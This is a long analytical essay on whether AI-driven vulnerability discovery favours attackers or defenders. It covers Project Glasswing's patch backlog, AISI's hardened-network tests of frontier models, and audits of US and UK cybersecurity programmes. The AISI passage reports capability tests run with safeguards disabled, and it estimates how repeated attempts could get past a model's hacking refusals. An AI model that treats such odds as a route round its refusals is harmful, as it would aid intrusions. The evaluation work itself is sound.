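Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attackers and defenders often shifts even when both sides improve equally. In their example, a country can afford to wall only half its border, so attackers go round the wall. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and attackers have to break through it, so the defender gains far more from the extra money.

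Their formula for software gives a similar result. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, independently and at random. If defenders fix everything they find, a fraction (N − D)/N of the flaws remains open, so attackers are left with about A × (N − D)/N zero-days. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds the same share p, attackers have about 100 × p × (1 − p) zero-days.

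| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws left to attackers if defenders fix all they find | Flaws left to attackers if defenders fix 12 percent of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 47 |
| 80 percent | 16 | 72 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 87 |

When attackers and defenders are both bad at finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly every flaw they find. Better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws. After that, better tools help defenders, who find so many flaws that attackers struggle to find one that is still open. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they expected automated tools for finding flaws to follow roughly this path.

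The last column of the table is much worse for defenders. If they fix only 12 percent of the flaws they find, every improvement in the tools helps attackers, who still have about 87 usable flaws when each side finds 99 percent. In general, if defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find, the number attackers can use peaks when each side finds a share 1/(2f) of all flaws. When f is below one half, that peak would lie beyond 100 percent, so every improvement in finding flaws helps attackers. Even defenders who fix 90 percent of the flaws they find would leave attackers about 11 at the 99 percent level, compared with one if they fixed everything they found.

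Garfinkel and Dafoe found a comparable problem in missile defence. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and nine in ten interceptors hit. On average, one missile gets through when the enemy fires ten, and ten get through when it fires 100, even though the ship also fires ten times as many interceptors. When a constant share of defences fails, the defender loses the benefit of covering every attack. The same happens when defenders find flaws but never fix them.

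The formula treats the two sides' discoveries as independent, but they will probably find many of the same flaws if both use similar AI models. If each side finds 50 flaws, 40 of them the same, and defenders fix all the flaws they find, attackers are left with 10 instead of the 25 in the table. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. The formula also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

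A count of flaws can also make defenders look safer than they are, since attackers may need only one. A company that uses 50 programs with one remaining flaw each still has 50 flaws, though many may be hard to reach or of little use. The formula also covers only undiscovered flaws in software, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left other problems, such as phishing, to future work.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

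Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large test of how much defenders gain from finding flaws. In April 2026, the company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

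Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. An outside security firm reproduces some of the flaws found, judges their severity and writes reports for the projects' maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

The May figures below appear in *What Anthropic’s Glasswing update says about AI and vulnerability work* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

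| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the backlog roughly tripled. Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws and maintainers kept patching at that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog.

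The backlog would be larger if it included everything the models had found. Anthropic lists 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms have reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent. If that rate held for all the candidates, the 629 patched flaws would be less than 2 percent of the real ones. The rate may not hold, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, and the confirmed total includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Still, an attacker with a similar model could find some of those flaws without waiting for anyone to review them.

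### Why so few patches

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches, and the November figures make it possible to check them.

One reason for the delay was that the project had only just begun. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. In May many maintainers were still early in this period. But by November, the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had all been with maintainers for at least 164 days. Even if every known patch had fixed one of those flaws, only 39 percent of them would have been patched. The true share could be somewhat higher because Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports, but it could also be much lower because many patches must have fixed flaws reported after May. The disclosure period therefore explains only part of the delay.

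Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these silent fixes and presumably doesn't find them all. But for the true share to reach one half, Anthropic would have to have missed about three patches for every one it found.

The third reason, which looks like the most important, was that maintainers had too much work. Many are volunteers, and they were already receiving many poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably counts only the bugs that had been fixed. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, about 71 percent, so most maintainers evidently knew about the problem.

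False alarms don't explain much of the backlog either. About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Even if half of those were wrong, far more than the firms' reviews suggest, the patched share would be only 18 percent.

Organisations can fix many flaws quickly when the code is their own. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Companies that used another Claude model to scan their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Those flaws may have been easier to fix than the open-source ones, so this rate is not directly comparable with the open-source rate. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers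 and coordinated disclosure.

Large software companies have also kept up better. Microsoft fixed about 570 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, 620 in August and 972 in September (Schneier, 2026, *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*). Each was a record at the time. These numbers show that a company with enough engineers can turn many discoveries into patches, but not how many flaws remain in Windows.

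### Doubts about the data

Bruce Schneier, the security expert who wrote that post, is sceptical of Anthropic's account. In June, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. His complaint is reasonable, because a company that sells an AI model benefits from impressive claims about what the model can find. But Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them.

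Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check later whether it changed the details. The fingerprints can't show that the thousands of secret findings are serious. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck found many discrepancies in this public record, including misleading dates, though it still considered AI tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because the company corrected its count, removing many duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn.

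These problems make the number of discoveries less reliable than the general pattern. Removing duplicates shrinks the backlog but doesn't produce patches. Mozilla's fixes and Microsoft's record updates, which don't rely on Anthropic's secret findings, also support the view that AI finds many real flaws.

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier doubts Anthropic's claims about its model's superiority more than he doubts the general trend. He points out that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and that another company reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He expects AI to make the world more dangerous in the short term, because flaws seem easier to find and exploit than to find and fix, and because many systems never receive patches. Like Buterin, he expects defenders to gain the advantage in the long term, partly because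 AI will get better at writing secure code.

That forecast resembles the curve in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. It is plausible for new software, because developers can fix flaws in it before release. It is less convincing for old software, where the share of flaws that get fixed could stay low for years no matter how good the tools become.

### From patch to protection

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it. The gap between release and installation matters more if AI also helps attackers work out what a patch fixes.

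Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hospitals use a program with a serious flaw, and that every two weeks half of those still unprotected install the patch. If attackers need two weeks to turn the patch into a working exploit, 500 hospitals are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 950 are still vulnerable. If hospitals patched twice as fast, that number would fall only to about 906. Half the hospitals would have to install the patch within a day to bring it back to 500.

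The usual timetable for publishing flaws was designed for slower attackers. At the rate in this example, about 108 of the 1,000 hospitals would still be vulnerable after 45 days, when researchers would normally publish the details. Attackers who can learn the details from the patch don't have to wait that long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch in hours. Patching that quickly would be a drastic change for a hospital that has to test each update on its scanners.

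Defenders may also be slower to use AI. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the agency, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One reason is probably that defenders lose more when AI makes a mistake. A criminal whose AI agent accidentally crashes a hospital's network loses one target among many, but a hospital whose own agent crashes the network while installing a patch has to cancel operations.

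The evidence from actual attacks is still mixed. Martin reported that by early November, British officials had seen record numbers of patches but no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using AI frameworks that security professionals had built to test networks, combined with cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers. According to Martin, the agency found that these tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

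Much of the immediate danger may therefore come from flaws and bad passwords that defenders already know about. Several AI models that reached real computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026 mostly got in by basic means too, such as reusing exposed login details, so finding many more zero-days would not have stopped them. The recent attacks are also poor evidence about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, because attackers who can still get in with old methods have little reason to use their best new ones.

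### The test on a hardened network

AISI's tests give a better idea of what the most capable models can do against stronger defences. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of it succeeded in six of ten.

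AISI then built Zero Energy, the harder network that the two OpenAI models later broke into. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network had separate sections for ordinary business, administration and research, a dedicated computer for the most powerful accounts, and software that automatically checked each machine for malicious activity. The models had a computer with access to the network but no login details for the company's accounts, and they had to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research section's administrator account.

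GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to last much longer.

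The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. No security team, human or AI, was watching it or responding to alarms. During a 15-hour attack, a good team would have had many chances to notice the attack and disconnect a machine. The test did not measure how often a team would have succeeded, or how well the models would have hidden from it. The machines also lacked the latest patches, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords in memory because it did not work well in the simulation.

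The models also started with more access than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. The results are therefore much better evidence about what an intruder can do once inside than about how easily it could get in. They are still worrying, because a real attacker may start with an employee's stolen password.

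The models also worked without the refusals and monitoring that an ordinary customer would face, because AISI had switched off the safeguards. OpenAI says that when its tests try to trick Astra into hacking, the model refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI more closely monitors accounts it considers risky.

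Other conditions of the test make it hard to conclude from the result that either attackers or defenders have the advantage. Zero Energy was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services. Real networks may have better commercial security tools, but they also have forgotten computers and careless employees. AISI thought better software around the models, larger budgets and guidance from a human expert could each improve the models' results.

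The models do less well on a wider range of targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports on tests that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is a large improvement, but the newer model still failed most of the challenges.

Neither test measured how much AI helps defenders. AISI could compare the two sides by giving one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra time to search for and repair flaws in Zero Energy, then having it defend the network against another copy. If the attacking copy still won nearly every time, that would be strong evidence that attackers gain more, at least on networks of this kind.

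### What defenders have that attackers lack

One fix can protect everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker's discovery is useful only until defenders find and fix the same flaw. Defenders may also have better information, because a company that keeps its source code secret can give its AI model the full code, while an outsider has to study the finished program. This advantage can last for years, but it ends if somebody steals the code. Defenders of open-source software, where Project Glasswing has its large backlog, don't have it, because attackers can read the code as easily as the maintainers can. But publishing code also lets more well-meaning people look for flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that research had not settled whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

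The easiest advantage for AI companies to give defenders is early access to the best models. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing* (2026). Early access gives these organisations time to search their code for flaws before attackers get similar tools. But Anthropic cannot control how long the advantage lasts, since another company may release a comparable model.

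Open-weight models put a rough limit on how long this head start lasts. The technology news site The Decoder reported on an AISI study in which these models matched the hacking abilities that the leading models had shown four months earlier. The gap was about seven months on The Last Ones. A run of 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed, cost about $85 with an older leading Claude model and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model is less capable, but an attacker could afford about 70 such runs for the price of one with Claude. AISI thought its tests might slightly underestimate open-weight models, so the real gap could be a little shorter.

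In four to seven months, an organisation like Mozilla can search its code, fix hundreds of flaws and send the new version to its users. In the same time, open-source maintainers working at their May-to-November pace would patch roughly 400 to 700 of the flaws that Project Glasswing reported, less than a sixth of the backlog.

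## What government cybersecurity programmes have achieved

Governments have paid for general hardening for more than twenty years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited American federal programmes for Congress, and the National Audit Office has audited British ones for Parliament. Most of these programmes delivered part of what officials had planned, often late. The auditors learned much less about how many attacks the programmes stopped.

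### EINSTEIN

In 2003 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began monitoring traffic between civilian agencies and the internet. The system is officially called the National Cybersecurity Protection System but is better known as EINSTEIN. The first version recorded which computers were communicating and when. From 2009 a second version compared the traffic with signatures (patterns from known attacks) and alerted analysts to any match. In 2013 DHS added a third version to block malicious traffic automatically.

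The US Department of Homeland Security had spent over $1.2 billion on its EINSTEIN system by the end of fiscal 2014 and expected the total to reach about $5.7 billion by fiscal 2018. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2016), EINSTEIN was only partly meeting its objectives, and one reason was that it relied entirely on signatures of known threats.

Suppose criminals send hospitals an image file that takes over the scanning software. Once analysts have a copy of the file, they can pick out a signature, a string of bytes that ordinary images never contain, and every sensor can look for it. But somebody has to discover the attack first, so the earliest victims get no protection. The criminals can also change the file to remove the string without breaking the exploit, or encrypt the traffic so that sensors cannot read it. An AI model that writes a slightly different exploit for each hospital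 would make signatures even less useful.

Another approach is to learn what normal traffic looks like and report departures from it. A records server that usually sends a few megabytes a night to a backup site would stand out if it suddenly sent 50 gigabytes abroad, even if nobody had seen that attack before. The US standards agency NIST recommended combining this approach with signatures. Looking for unusual traffic produces more false alarms, however, so DHS had some reason to begin with signatures. If sensors examine 100 million connections a day and wrongly flag one in 100,000, analysts have 1,000 false alarms to check daily.

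EINSTEIN's signatures did not cover most known attacks either. GAO compared them with 489 flaws published in 2014 for five common programs, including Flash, Java and Microsoft Office, and found at least some coverage for 29, or about 6 percent. A closer look at ten common flaws found reasonable coverage of one, partial coverage of seven and none of the other two. Coverage was better for 12 advanced persistent threats, NIST's term for skilled and well-funded attackers such as states, with eight covered reasonably well and four partially. GAO compared lists and documents and did not test the sensors with attacks, so even a covered attack might have got through.

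DHS officials replied that EINSTEIN was never meant to stop everything. Each agency was responsible for its own security, and EINSTEIN added a basic layer of protection and a view across the whole government. They said its main purpose was to protect against states, which often use zero-days, but they also said they had no way to identify a zero-day until somebody announced it. That weakens their defence, but a signature could still reveal a foreign group exploiting a new flaw if a spy agency had learned which internet addresses or tools the group used. DHS did use classified information in this way. But most of its signatures were also available in commercial products, and it acknowledged that many agencies' own systems probably had more signatures than EINSTEIN did. Agencies without good systems of their own had the most to gain.

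Blocking attacks went worse than detecting them. Only 5 of the 23 agencies that had to use EINSTEIN were receiving any intrusion prevention, and only one of those appeared to have fully adopted it for email. The system could filter email and block connections to known malicious addresses, but it did not yet check web content. DHS abandoned plans for a more ambitious system in 2012 because it would have cost too much to run.

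Adoption was slow for mostly mundane reasons. Some agencies' internet providers could not yet offer the service. One agency was unsure whether the law allowed it to take part, given the sensitive information it held, and others worried about disrupting their email. The providers also had to find staff with security clearances, since DHS was using classified information to filter unclassified traffic. Even detection had gaps, because four of the five agencies that GAO studied closely did not send all their traffic past the sensors. This was partly because the sensors lacked capacity and partly because some connections to outside partners bypassed them.

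Alerts also did not always reach the agency under attack. DHS believed it had sent those five agencies 74 alerts in fiscal 2014, but they had received only 56. The agencies considered 31 alerts timely and useful, or 42 percent of the 74, and seven were false alarms.

DHS reported on the system's performance with three main measures.

| Measure | Result for fiscal 2014 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
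| Share of the 23 agencies' internet traffic that sensors monitored | 88.5 percent | Whether the sensors could recognise an attack |
| Share of detected incidents reported to the agency within 30 minutes | 87.2 percent (259 of 297) | Whether the alert was correct or useful |
| Share of known malicious traffic blocked | DHS had 389 threat indicators in use | Attacks that matched no indicator |

Spending since 2003 averaged about $100 million a year, so the 297 incidents detected in fiscal 2014 cost roughly $340,000 each, though the money also paid for tools to analyse attacks. This would be a bargain if a single alert prevented a breach like the one that the government's personnel office reported in 2015, when intruders reached the background-check files of 21.5 million people. None of DHS's measures could show whether any alert had done so, or whether the agencies' own tools would have caught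 the same intruders, which would make the spending a waste.

Homeland Security secretary Jeh Johnson said that EINSTEIN was still being rolled out and had already helped the authorities spot attacks (The Washington Times, 2016). Despite the criticism, the Obama administration asked for $19 billion for cybersecurity in its next budget within two weeks of GAO's report, according to FedTech's *DHS Defends Einstein Cyberdefense System* (2016).

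GAO later closed all nine of its recommendations on EINSTEIN as implemented, but DHS met two of them by finding out whether it could detect unusual behaviour and scan more kinds of traffic, without having to add either ability. Another recommendation called for measures of how well the system worked. DHS's new measures included how long it took to collect and connect related events, which is again a measure of speed. In December 2018, almost three years after the original audit, GAO's *Information Security* (2018) reported that EINSTEIN still could not scan encrypted traffic. The government had also omitted a comparison with the costs and benefits of commercial tools from a report that the law required.

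### Looking inside the networks

EINSTEIN monitored the boundary of each network, and in 2012 DHS set up another programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), to monitor what was inside. Automated tools list the devices and software on an agency's network and compare their settings with the government's standards. The results go to the agency's dashboard and then to a federal one that CISA runs. In principle, officials can then see which machines still need a patch, so the programme addresses the delay between releasing a patch and installing it. Unlike a signature, a patch also works against attackers nobody has seen before.

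GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) puts the estimated cost of the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme at around $10 billion through 2031. DHS pays for the tools at first, and each agency must then pay to keep them running. GAO judged that CDM had met two of its four goals: reducing agencies' exposure to known flaws and bad settings, and improving their response to incidents. Officials at 22 of the 23 agencies said it had helped reduce their exposure, and officials at 14 said it had improved their response at least somewhat.

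This is a much better result than EINSTEIN's, but the evidence is mostly officials' opinions of tools that DHS had bought for their agencies. The officials know their own networks, so their opinions deserve some weight, but an agency can find a tool helpful and still leave thousands of machines unpatched. The agencies were also not asked to compare themselves with similar ones that lacked the tools.

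CDM only partly met its other goals, which were to give officials a view of security across the government and to simplify reporting. By 2025, 13 years after the programme began, 21 of the 23 agencies had not fully implemented the parts that protect networks and data. Several said they were waiting for CISA's guidance. Four agencies said the programme had helped automate their reports, but seven said they had to correct errors in the data by hand.

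Errors and omissions matter in a programme like this because staff are unlikely to patch a machine they don't know they have. The White House budget office requires agencies to report at least 90 percent of their government-issued equipment through CDM, so an agency with 50,000 devices could comply with 5,000 of them missing from its dashboard. In 2020, GAO found that none of the three agencies it checked had effectively met all the key requirements for keeping track of its equipment. DHS and two of the agencies have since carried out all of GAO's recommendations from that review, but the third still had work to do in 2025.

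GAO still listed all four of the 2025 recommendations as open in May 2026. DHS said it was updating its catalogue of tools and its plan for correcting data, and it hoped to introduce the first new tools for cloud services by the end of fiscal 2026 if funding was available.

### How the agencies rated overall

Federal agencies also have inspectors general, who are independent internal watchdogs. GAO's 2018 audit noted that, for fiscal 2017, inspectors general at 17 of the 23 agencies reported that their agency had not implemented its security programme effectively. The inspectors assessed how well each agency could identify risks, protect its systems, detect intruders, respond to them and recover.

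The White House budget office used the same five headings in the same year and gave more favourable ratings. It decided that 13 agencies were managing their overall risk and 10 were not. Inspectors had reported ineffective programmes at 17 of the 23 agencies, so at least seven of the 13 had a bad rating from their own inspector. The two may have had different standards for what counts as good enough. Both assessments can still be useful, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat "17 of 23" as a measurement of how easily somebody could break in.

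Agencies evidently still had gaps in their security after carrying out most of their auditors' advice. GAO had made more than 3,000 recommendations on cybersecurity since 2010, and agencies had implemented all but about 700 of them by November 2018. In September 2018, 21 of the 23 agencies had still not made all the improvements to email security that DHS had ordered. Fewer than half of the agencies that used cloud services reported monitoring them.

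A constant rating might conceal real progress, because what an agency has to protect keeps changing. An agency that finishes protecting its own servers and then moves its records to a cloud service has new problems, and inspectors will mark it down for not having solved them yet. But attackers also adapt to the new systems, so progress against an old standard may not make an agency any harder to break into.

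### Sharing warnings and helping local government

Other American programmes try to protect organisations outside the federal government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about attacks with the government and one another. A bank that notices a new kind of malicious email can warn other banks, which can then block it. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program gives money to states and towns, many of which cannot afford security specialists.

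Both depend on decisions in Congress. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that the sharing law is due to expire on 11 December 2026, despite support from business groups and both parties. Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, has been the main obstacle to renewing it. Bennie Thompson, who is likely to lead the corresponding House committee from January, wants to extend the grants and give more help to poorly funded sectors, especially water.

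Business support for the sharing law suggests that companies find it useful, though some may mainly value the protection from lawsuits. Fewer than half of the EINSTEIN alerts that DHS counted were both received and useful, so the amount of information sent is a poor measure of how well such schemes work. Grants should not be judged only by what they buy either, because a town can use a grant to buy monitoring software within a year but cannot safely hire someone to respond to the alarms if the money may stop.

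### The United Kingdom

Britain has committed more money to each successive national cybersecurity strategy. The government provided £650 million for its 2011 strategy and £1.9 billion for the 2016–2021 programme, and in 2021 it announced another £2.6 billion, half of it for government departments.

The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* repeats the office's 2019 finding that the Cabinet Office had made mistakes in setting up the £1.9 billion programme, and that the government therefore did not know whether it would meet the programme's goals. This is a more basic failure than missing a target, because officials cannot move money from bad projects to good ones if they cannot tell which are working.

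In 2022 the government set clearer targets. It aimed to harden its most important functions significantly by 2025 and to make the whole public sector resilient to known flaws and attack methods by 2030. It also began using independent assessors to check critical systems, under a scheme called GovAssure. The 58 systems assessed in 2024 had significant gaps, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that several basic safeguards were weak, including keeping track of equipment, monitoring for intruders and planning how to respond to them.

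Departments were also using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. It gave 28 percent of them its worst rating for risk. TechInformed's *UK government is facing a severe cyber threat* reports that half of the systems at risk had no funded plan for repair. One in three cybersecurity jobs in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and several departments had more than half of their security posts vacant. According to Government Transformation's *Government Cyber Resilience report*, tight budgets had also forced some organisations to delay or shrink their plans, and there was confusion about who was responsible for what.

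The National Audit Office found that resilience was lower than the government had previously estimated, but it did not conclude that the £1.9 billion had achieved nothing. The earlier estimates may have been too optimistic, and security may not have got worse. Independent assessment is valuable because it can correct such estimates. A government that began checking its systems properly would probably find problems at first even if its programme was working.

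### CISA's budget and the response to AI hacking

The US agency responsible for much of this work has been shrinking. CISA, which has run EINSTEIN and CDM since its creation in 2018, had about 3,732 funded positions in 2025. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025) reported that the Trump administration wanted to reduce this to 2,649 in fiscal 2026 and cut the agency's budget by nearly $500 million. Congress has the final say on such requests, but many employees left before it decided. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that nearly 1,000 employees, around a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs by August 2026.

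The administration then proposed a further cut of up to $707 million for fiscal 2027, which would leave CISA with about $2 billion. The Next Web's *Trump's FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* (2026) reports that the White House called this a long-overdue refocusing of the agency. A source familiar with Trump's thinking gave Axios a more personal explanation, that the president associated CISA with its former director's statement that the 2020 election had been secure. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) mentions that some experts had doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts. Those doubts are a respectable argument for spending less by closing weak programmes, but not for cutting staff across the board.

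CISA has since resumed hiring. It planned to recruit more than 300 people in 2026, and in September about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all these candidates start, they will replace only a quarter of those who left. The agency has gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director. At a confirmation hearing in November, the president's nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, avoided questions about CISA's budget and staffing, according to Geller (2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

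CISA's budget for the year was still unknown in early December. The agency was running on temporary funding that was due to end on 11 December, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had published its bill for the department only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. This uncertainty makes it difficult to run a programme like CDM, whose new cloud tools depend on the budget.

The cuts came as AI models were becoming much better at hacking. Axios quotes an industry source who described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". The agency did not replace its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it was not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos Preview.

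In May 2026 the administration was preparing an executive order on AI security, but it postponed the signing. Under the draft, the Treasury would have set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and their fixes, with help from CISA, the White House and the National Security Agency. Axios described this as a smaller role for CISA, which had been the central agency for identifying and warning about flaws that attackers can use.

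A clearinghouse could be useful if it removes duplicates and tells a water company which of a thousand new flaws affect its pumps. But Project Glasswing already had thousands of reported flaws without a known patch, so another list would do little about the main shortage, which is of patches. The clearinghouse would have to pay people to write and install them, or at least help them do it. People could also easily misjudge its success by the number of flaws it listed, which would rise quickly whether or not anybody fixed them.

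### What the audits can show

Auditors can establish that an agency has not installed a tool, or that a department does not know what equipment it owns. Such findings are useful and usually reliable. It is much harder to establish how many attacks a programme prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

A cybersecurity programme can prevent breaches even if the total rises after it starts. Suppose a government suffers 40 serious breaches a year, pays for a new programme and then suffers 50. If attackers doubled their efforts in the meantime, there might have been 80 breaches without the programme, so it prevented 30. If they increased their efforts by only a quarter, it prevented none. Better monitoring makes the programme even harder to judge, because a department that finds intruders it would once have missed will report more breaches.

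Britain lacked good figures for the threat. The National Audit Office noted in *Cyber security and resilience* (October 2025) that the National Cyber Security Centre had not published a unified statistical analysis of cyber threats to the public sector. The centre had managed 430 incidents in the year to August 2024, of which it considered 89 nationally significant. Such counts are useful, but they depend on what victims notice and report.

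Even if we don't know how many attacks a programme prevents, we can calculate how many it would have to prevent to be worth the money. The National Audit Office put the directly attributable costs of the October 2023 attack on the British Library at £600,000. If every attack cost that much, the £2.6 billion announced in 2021 would have to prevent more than 4,000 attacks to pay for itself. But the £600,000 covers only the victim's direct costs, and an attack that closed hospitals would do far more harm. If there were 89 nationally significant incidents a year for three years, and the money prevented one more for each that occurred, it would have prevented 267. To justify the spending, preventing each one would need to be worth a little under £10 million. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether the money has prevented anything like that many.

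Comparing agencies that have a programme with agencies that don't would give better evidence, and slow adoption makes this possible. When 5 of 23 agencies had EINSTEIN's intrusion prevention, auditors could in principle have compared them with the other 18. But the five were agencies whose internet providers and lawyers were ready, so they were not a random sample and may have been better run in other ways.

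The programme's effect on rare disasters is also hard to measure. Suppose each of the five agencies would normally suffer one disastrous breach every ten years, and the programme halves that risk. Over a decade, the five together would suffer two or three disastrous breaches instead of five. But if the programme did nothing, there would still be about a one in eight chance of two or fewer, so even a good ten-year record could easily be luck.

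The same difficulty applies to the cuts at CISA. In August 2026 a group of Democratic lawmakers wrote that little is known about the impact of the cuts and asked GAO to study it (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). If breaches rise, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the loss of a thousand employees or attackers' access to better AI models. If breaches don't rise, people who favour the cuts may conclude too quickly that the employees were unnecessary.

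Governments could get quicker answers by hiring skilled people to attack their networks before and after a programme begins. These tests show whether a determined intruder can still get in, though not how many real attacks the programme prevents, and governments can repeat them as often as they like. CISA used to have a red team that did this kind of work, but according to The Next Web, it no longer exists.

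## Why money is hard to turn into security

Companies have much the same trouble as governments. They spend their own money to protect their own computers, and intruders still get in. Bad management explains part of this, but competent people who spend sensibly can also end up with insecure systems. Economists and engineers have studied the reasons for about 25 years. Money can remove some of the causes, others require a change in the law, and a few should shrink as AI makes skilled work cheaper.

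### How much a sensible company spends

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a simple model of how much a company should spend on protecting its data. Suppose somebody is certain to attack. Let v be the chance that the attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, L the company's loss if it does, and S(z, v) the chance that it succeeds after the company has spent z. The spending prevents an expected loss of (v − S(z, v))L, so the company should choose the z that maximises

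(v − S(z, v))L − z.

In other words, it should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a company that spends nothing on security has a 50 percent chance of a breach (v = 0.5), a breach would lose it $4 million (L), and spending z dollars lowers the chance to S = v/(1 + z/100,000). The first $100,000 halves the chance to 25 percent, but the next $100,000 lowers it only to about 17 percent. The last dollar spent prevents 20/(1 + z/100,000)² dollars of expected loss, which equals one dollar when z is about $347,000. The company should therefore spend that much, which leaves an 11 percent chance of a breach even if no one has made a mistake. Lowering the chance to 5 percent would cost another $553,000 and prevent only $247,000 of expected loss.

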